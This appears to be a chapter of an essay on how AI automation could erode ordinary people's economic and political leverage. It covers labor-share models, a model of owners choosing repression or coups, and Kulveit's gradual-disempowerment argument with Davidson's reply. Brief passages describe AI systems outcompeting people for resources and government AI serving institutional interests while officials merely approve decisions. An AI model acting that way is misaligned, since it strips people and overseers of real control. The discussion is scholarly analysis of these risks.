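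People in places with full voting rights did better than the weavers and farm laborers, but they also lived in much richer countries with modern welfare states. Most of the government money they received came through national programs that already covered everyone, so governments did not have to decide to help miners or furniture workers in particular. When residents wanted something that no existing rule gave them, such as keeping a mine open, they usually did not get it.

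This evidence suggests that votes protect people's incomes better than they protect people's control over economic decisions. The miners' loss of control supports the dependence thesis, since they had been able to stop closures when the country could not do without their coal. The thesis explains less well why governments kept supporting these places for decades.

Other countries have responded to displaced workers in different ways. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, mention that Mexico repressed miners when fears of displacement grew, while the United States compensated miners after coal strikes in 1902 and 1943. In the 1990s, Brazil met protests over land with both force and concessions. The American miners' success fits well with the thesis that institutions answer to people because they need their work, since the country was running short of heating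 coal in 1902 and was at war in 1943.

None of these cases shows what would happen if a whole population were no longer needed. The vast majority of American workers had no direct exposure to the surge in Chinese imports, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*. Eastern Germany had about one resident for every four in the west, so giving each easterner €4,000 a year cost each westerner about €1,000. If there had been four easterners for every westerner, the same payments would have cost each westerner about €16,000.

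An economy run by machines might easily produce enough to pay for such support. But workers elsewhere both funded the pensions and disability benefits and relied on them, and they could still strike or withhold taxes if a government tried to take them away. This protected miners and furniture workers even after they had lost their own bargaining power.

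## What could happen if AI did most of the work

The miners and furniture workers who lost their jobs still lived among people whose work their countries needed. If AI took over most work everywhere, countries might still need the work of only a small group, such as engineers and soldiers. No country has come close to this, so forecasts rely on economic models and early signs of where AI is replacing people.

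### How replaceable people are at the end of 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A customer with such a project could therefore use AI instead of a person about two times in five. But the index covers only work that people can deliver online, and freelancers were already among the easiest workers to replace.

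So far, AI has had a much smaller effect on jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In France, companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but the Banque de France (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount in *Generative AI*.

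It is not clear how much of this AI has caused. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and says AI may be partly responsible. Research by Iscenko and Millet, cited in a review by the think tank Brookings, found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and fits the rise in interest rates better.

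The evidence from the labor share is also unclear. The official American measure reached a record low in 2026, but the economist Joel Prakken argues that, measured correctly, the share has not fallen since ChatGPT appeared.

Employers evidently still depend on people for most work. But if they replace people with AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, workers may lose leverage without mass layoffs to protest, and people who are never hired can't go on strike.

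### Whether the labor share must fall toward zero

Most economic models of complete automation imply that labor's share of income falls toward zero. If machines can do everything people can, and there are far more machines than people, the owners of the machines will collect nearly all the income. Workers would not necessarily get poorer, since wages can rise while labor's share falls.

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell considers why this might not happen. People may always want some things from other people, such as live music and sport. Even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labor share high. Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

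*10 × (1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)*

Here K is the amount of machine-made goods per person and L is the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people no more than 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction as people fill their homes with them, while human services stay scarce because there is at most one worker per person. Prices depend on how much people value one more unit of each, so if L stays at 1, spending shifts toward human services:

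| Machine-made goods per person | Labor share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell still thinks workers' share of income will probably approach zero. Land and natural beaches will stay scarce too, and their owners could collect much of the income. Armies and law firms compete with one another, so each side may want more machines however many it already has. People also have limited time, so someone who prefers a driverless taxi might not take one with a driver even if it were free.

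Trammell also expects inventors to keep creating new things for people to want, which would raise the 10 in the formula. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would eventually earn nearly all the income, once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts. But people invented cars and smartphones, and wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation now make up less than 0.6 percent of American GDP.

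Other economists are less convinced that labor's share of income will vanish. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, Albrecht (2026) says most estimates find that companies cannot easily replace labor with capital. If so, more machines would make workers relatively scarce and raise their share. But these estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people to run them, so they may be a poor guide to full automation.

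AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers do a huge number of tasks but receive only a small share of spending, because they do each task cheaply. Very cheap AI might likewise leave most spending for whatever work people still did. This is a good argument as long as some valuable work needs people, but it doesn't settle whether any such work would remain.

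A high labor share would not necessarily give people much leverage. If most workers were performers, a strike would stop performances but not food production or the electricity supply. The government would still need the taxes on their wages, so it might have more reason to listen to them than their employers would.

People could also keep their jobs without being needed. Fortune (2026) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI never takes over much of today's work because that work matters too little to growth to be worth automating. Such an economy could have low unemployment even though it would lose little if most workers stayed home.

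### When owners prefer repression to sharing

The 2026 model by Acemoglu and colleagues examines what the owners of machines might do as the labor share falls. It divides society into owners, who have all the machines, and workers, who live on wages. Production consists of many tasks, and either a machine or a worker can do each one. In the simplest version, a unit of machinery does as much as a worker, so market competition keeps their pay equal:

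*labor share = workers ÷ (workers + units of machinery)*

If there are nine units of machinery for each worker, the labor share is 10 percent.

Some workers then get a chance to revolt. Anyone who joins gives up a wage, *w*, and bears another burden, *c*, such as the risk of injury. If enough people join, the revolt succeeds and each participant gains *b*, which is larger when the owners are richer. If too few join, they gain nothing.

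Workers have only a rough idea of how many people a revolt needs. In the model, this leads a worker who is undecided about joining to treat every level of participation, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. If success requires 60 percent of potential rebels, this worker sees a 40 percent chance of success. With a wage of 30, a direct cost of 10 and a gain of 100, joining is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, the same as the wage. Revolts therefore succeed when they need 60 percent or less, and fail when they need more. If every requirement from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the owners survive 40 percent of the time:

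*chance that the owners survive = (w + c) ÷ b*

This formula implies that workers become more dangerous to owners as owners need them less, because the workers have less to lose and more to gain by revolting. The dependence thesis predicts nearly the opposite, because in this model workers' power comes from revolt rather than from withholding work. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that only a small part of the workforce gets the chance to revolt, so the economy is barely affected when those people stop working.

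Each company saves money by automating, but the added risk of revolt falls on all owners. A government that represents the owners therefore has a reason to limit automation. If it has no other way to prevent a revolt, it chooses the level of automation that gives workers the highest total wages, but only to protect the owners. Some rulers are said to have acted on similar concerns. The Roman emperor Vespasian reportedly rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but refused to use it because he wanted to keep feeding the poor. Elizabeth I is supposed to have rejected a knitting machine because it would ruin her subjects.

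The government has two other options. It can tax everyone and pay for public services that rebels would lose, or it can use repression, which costs a fixed fraction of output, *R*, and reduces the chance of a successful revolt to a fixed level, *χ*. If *c* is zero, the owners' expected incomes are:

*redistribution: output × (α ÷ 2)² ÷ [β × (α − labor share)]*

*repression: output × (1 − χ) × (1 − labor share − R)*

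Here α is the value to workers of each unit of public spending, and β measures how strongly the owners' wealth tempts people to revolt. The formula for redistribution assumes that the government picks the best tax rate for the owners. The table uses α = 3, β = 4, R = 0.2 and χ = 0.05, and fixes output at 100:

| | Labor share 60% | Labor share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate under redistribution | 37.5% | 48% |
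| Chance that the owners survive under redistribution | 94% | 42% |
| Owners' expected income from redistribution | 23.4 | 19.4 |
| Owners' expected income from repression | 19.0 | 66.5 |

When labor receives 60 percent of income, the owners do slightly better by sharing. When it receives 10 percent, they do more than three times better by using repression. At 10 percent, even a tax of nearly half leaves people so much to gain from revolt that they would win more often than not. Repression costs 20 at either share, although the owners have far more to protect when labor receives 10 percent.

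The table leaves out how each choice affects output. In the full model, a repressive government automates more than would maximize output, and a redistributing one automates less. A society may begin with redistribution and switch to repression as machines accumulate, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues find that creating new tasks for workers does not change the point at which the government switches.

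### What repression costs

The switch to repression depends heavily on the assumption that repression costs a fixed share of output. Acemoglu and colleagues reason that a government needs trained forces willing to act against protesters, which are expensive however many grievances people have. That is plausible for the cost of creating these forces, but a desperate majority would probably need more policing than a contented one.

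In the example, however, the cost of repression could rise a long way without changing the result. At a labor share of 10 percent, the owners would return to redistribution only if repression cost about 70 percent of output, compared with about 15 percent at a labor share of 60 percent. By American estimates, even North Korea spends only perhaps a quarter of its output on its armed forces.

Repression also reduces the work a country gets from its people, because frightened people work badly or emigrate. This loss would shrink if machines did the work. People's usefulness may therefore protect them in a way the model leaves out, since a country that mistreats them loses some of their work. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that AI could also make repression easier directly, through surveillance.

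The model is less convincing about how people would behave. Most people in Marienthal became resigned when their factory closed, and owners facing a resigned population might not need to share or repress. In the model, the government also has no reason to combine sharing with repression, although Bismarck built a welfare state while banning socialist organizations. The model also leaves out soldiers who might refuse orders. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the subject still needs systematic evidence.

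### When owners might overthrow democracy

In an extension of the model, the country starts as a democracy and workers, who are the majority, set the highest tax rate the government can enforce. The owners can pay for a coup and then rule by repression. If output stays the same, they prefer a coup when:

*tax rate > 1 − (1 − χ) × (1 − R ÷ owners' share of income)*

With the same numbers as before, the owners accept taxes of up to 52.5 percent when they receive 40 percent of income, but only up to about 26 percent when they receive 90 percent. Repression would cost them half of their income in the first case and less than a quarter in the second, so a coup becomes more worthwhile for them as they get richer.

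Democracies have rarely collapsed in rich countries, but those countries still needed workers, so this record is only partly reassuring. A stronger objection is that the model treats owners as a single group that can act together. Real owners disagree about many things, and some depend on stable courts and foreign customers. They might also find it easier to keep elections and use their money to influence them. Acemoglu and colleagues name lobbying and campaign contributions as important omissions that could make a coup unnecessary.

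### How losses in the economy and the state could reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without a coup. Companies that replace people with AI gain money and political influence, and have reason to use both to win rules that favor further automation. These rules help them replace more people and gain more influence. Employers already face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions when they hire people, but few comparable costs when they use AI.

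As wages shrink, the government raises more of its money from AI companies and has less reason to listen to everyone else. It may also use AI to influence what people believe, which would make it harder for them to organize. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will then have more reason to use AI, which could speed up the shift to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on investments or a basic income, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

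Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment, but it would make people more dependent on the state. Suppose one person earns $40,000 and receives $5,000 in benefits, while another has no job and receives $45,000 from the government. If the government stopped paying, the first would lose a ninth of their income and the second would lose all of theirs. People who lived on investments would also depend on the state, because they would need it to protect their property and would have no wage to fall back on if it didn't.

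Nobody has measured how strong this feedback is. It has not always dominated, since many industrial companies grew richer during the twentieth century while unions and welfare states also grew. But those companies needed large workforces, and Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about what happens when companies no longer do.

### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

The researcher Tom Davidson gives the most detailed reply to this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks people would remain economically powerful as a group because some of them would own the machines. Wages might disappear, but the income would go to these owners, who could use AI to invest it. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it.

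Davidson also finds it hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies could lose control by accident. There are few of them, they would have strong reasons to cooperate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers where their choices were leading. He guesses that a future in which AI systems do what people want but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. He adds that a gradual problem would give people time to respond, and that handing decisions to trustworthy AI might lead to better ones.

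Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over how the government spends it. Kulveit expects government AI systems to serve the interests of the institution itself, which could leave the officials nominally in charge doing little more than approving decisions made for them. He also thinks that the people or machines producing most of a society's culture can change what consumers want, even if those consumers have most of the money.

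Another participant in the discussion objected that British kings did not simply become irrelevant over time. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way knowing this. This is a good objection to the claim that rulers could lose power without noticing. It also supports part of the dependence thesis, because kings gave up power to people who could force them to.

Kulveit and Davidson disagree mainly about whether those at the top would keep control. Their disagreement matters less for everyone else, because Davidson accepts that states would have less incentive to look after citizens whose work they did not need, and that power could become concentrated among owners, executives and officials. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes giving AI agents a form of corporation, is more optimistic. It relies on people keeping the power to vote, elect representatives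 and regulate AI, but does not explain what would keep that power effective.

### Voters who might stop the process

Voters could also intervene while most of them still have jobs. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (Hall, 2026) argues that if the economy boomed while people lost work, voters would be furious at being left out and might prevent the boom. Hall expects them to demand bans on AI in some industries, much higher taxes, and possibly the breakup of the largest AI companies.

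Hall predicts a serious backlash if American unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and most people blame AI. Past elections suggest that the president's party loses roughly one point of the vote for each point that unemployment rises, so the Republicans could lose about two points if unemployment rose by two points before the 2028 election. Donald Trump would have lost in 2024 with two points less. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The estimate also comes mostly from periods when unemployment rose and growth slowed together, unlike in the scenario he describes.

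Job losses could anger many more voters than those who are laid off, because people also judge the economy by what happens to friends and neighbors. But voters did not yet seem very concerned when Hall wrote in the spring of 2026. In a Fox News poll that let people name their most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent mentioned AI.

The official unemployment rate may also be a poor warning sign, because it could stay low while millions stopped looking for work, as happened on a smaller scale in the British coalfields. Hall cites a survey in which economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly, while their forecasts for the share of people working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from about 45 to 65 percent.

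People today may have a better chance of stopping AI from taking over most jobs than the handloom weavers had of stopping power looms, because they can vote and many more of them may be at risk. But they would have to act before automation makes them easy to ignore. A government that blocked AI would also give up some of AI's benefits, and it might face pressure to reverse course if other countries kept adopting it.

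### Whether rights secured early would last

Several writers want governments to make commitments while people still have leverage, which is partly why Irwin and colleagues propose their token tax. But a government that no longer had a reason to pass such a tax might want to repeal it, so an early law would last only if it were written to be difficult to repeal.

Hall doubts that AI companies can create this kind of commitment on their own. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and a 32-hour week, and Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds and taxes on computing. He compares such plans to a settlement offer made before the other side has joined the negotiations. The New Deal, by contrast, followed strikes and pressure from more radical politicians. Hall would rather have companies publish data on AI's effects and commit to sharing profits automatically if unemployment reaches a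 set level. A trigger based on labor's share of income might work better, since it could take effect even if people left the workforce and were no longer counted as unemployed.

Davidson suggests that the government tax AI and give each person a sum to invest, letting them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without needing a new payment from the state each year. At a 4 percent return, an income of $20,000 a year would require $500,000 per person. Providing that for every American would take about $170 trillion, close to everything American households own today. The plan would probably have to wait for a much richer economy or start with smaller sums.

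The earlier example shows how much ownership might help. When the labor share is 10 percent, the other 90 goes to the machines' owners. If workers owned five ninths of the machines, they would receive 60 in total, 50 from the machines and 10 from wages. The remaining owners would receive 40, as they did when the labor share was 60 percent, and would again do slightly better by sharing than by repression. But this works only if a repressive government would leave the workers' machines alone. If it could take them for the other owners, repression would again be worth 66.5 to those owners.

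Broad ownership could make confiscation harder if judges, soldiers and officials also had shares to lose, although a government could exempt their shares. The original franchise model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, and ownership would need similar protection. Norway and Alaska at least partly kept their promises about oil money, but both governments still had reasons to answer to their residents.

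Britain's royal family has kept palaces and a large income long after losing the power to demand them, so a group can keep its privileges after it loses its leverage. But supporting one family costs little. Supporting most of the population would cost far more, and owners would have much more to gain by breaking a promise to do so.
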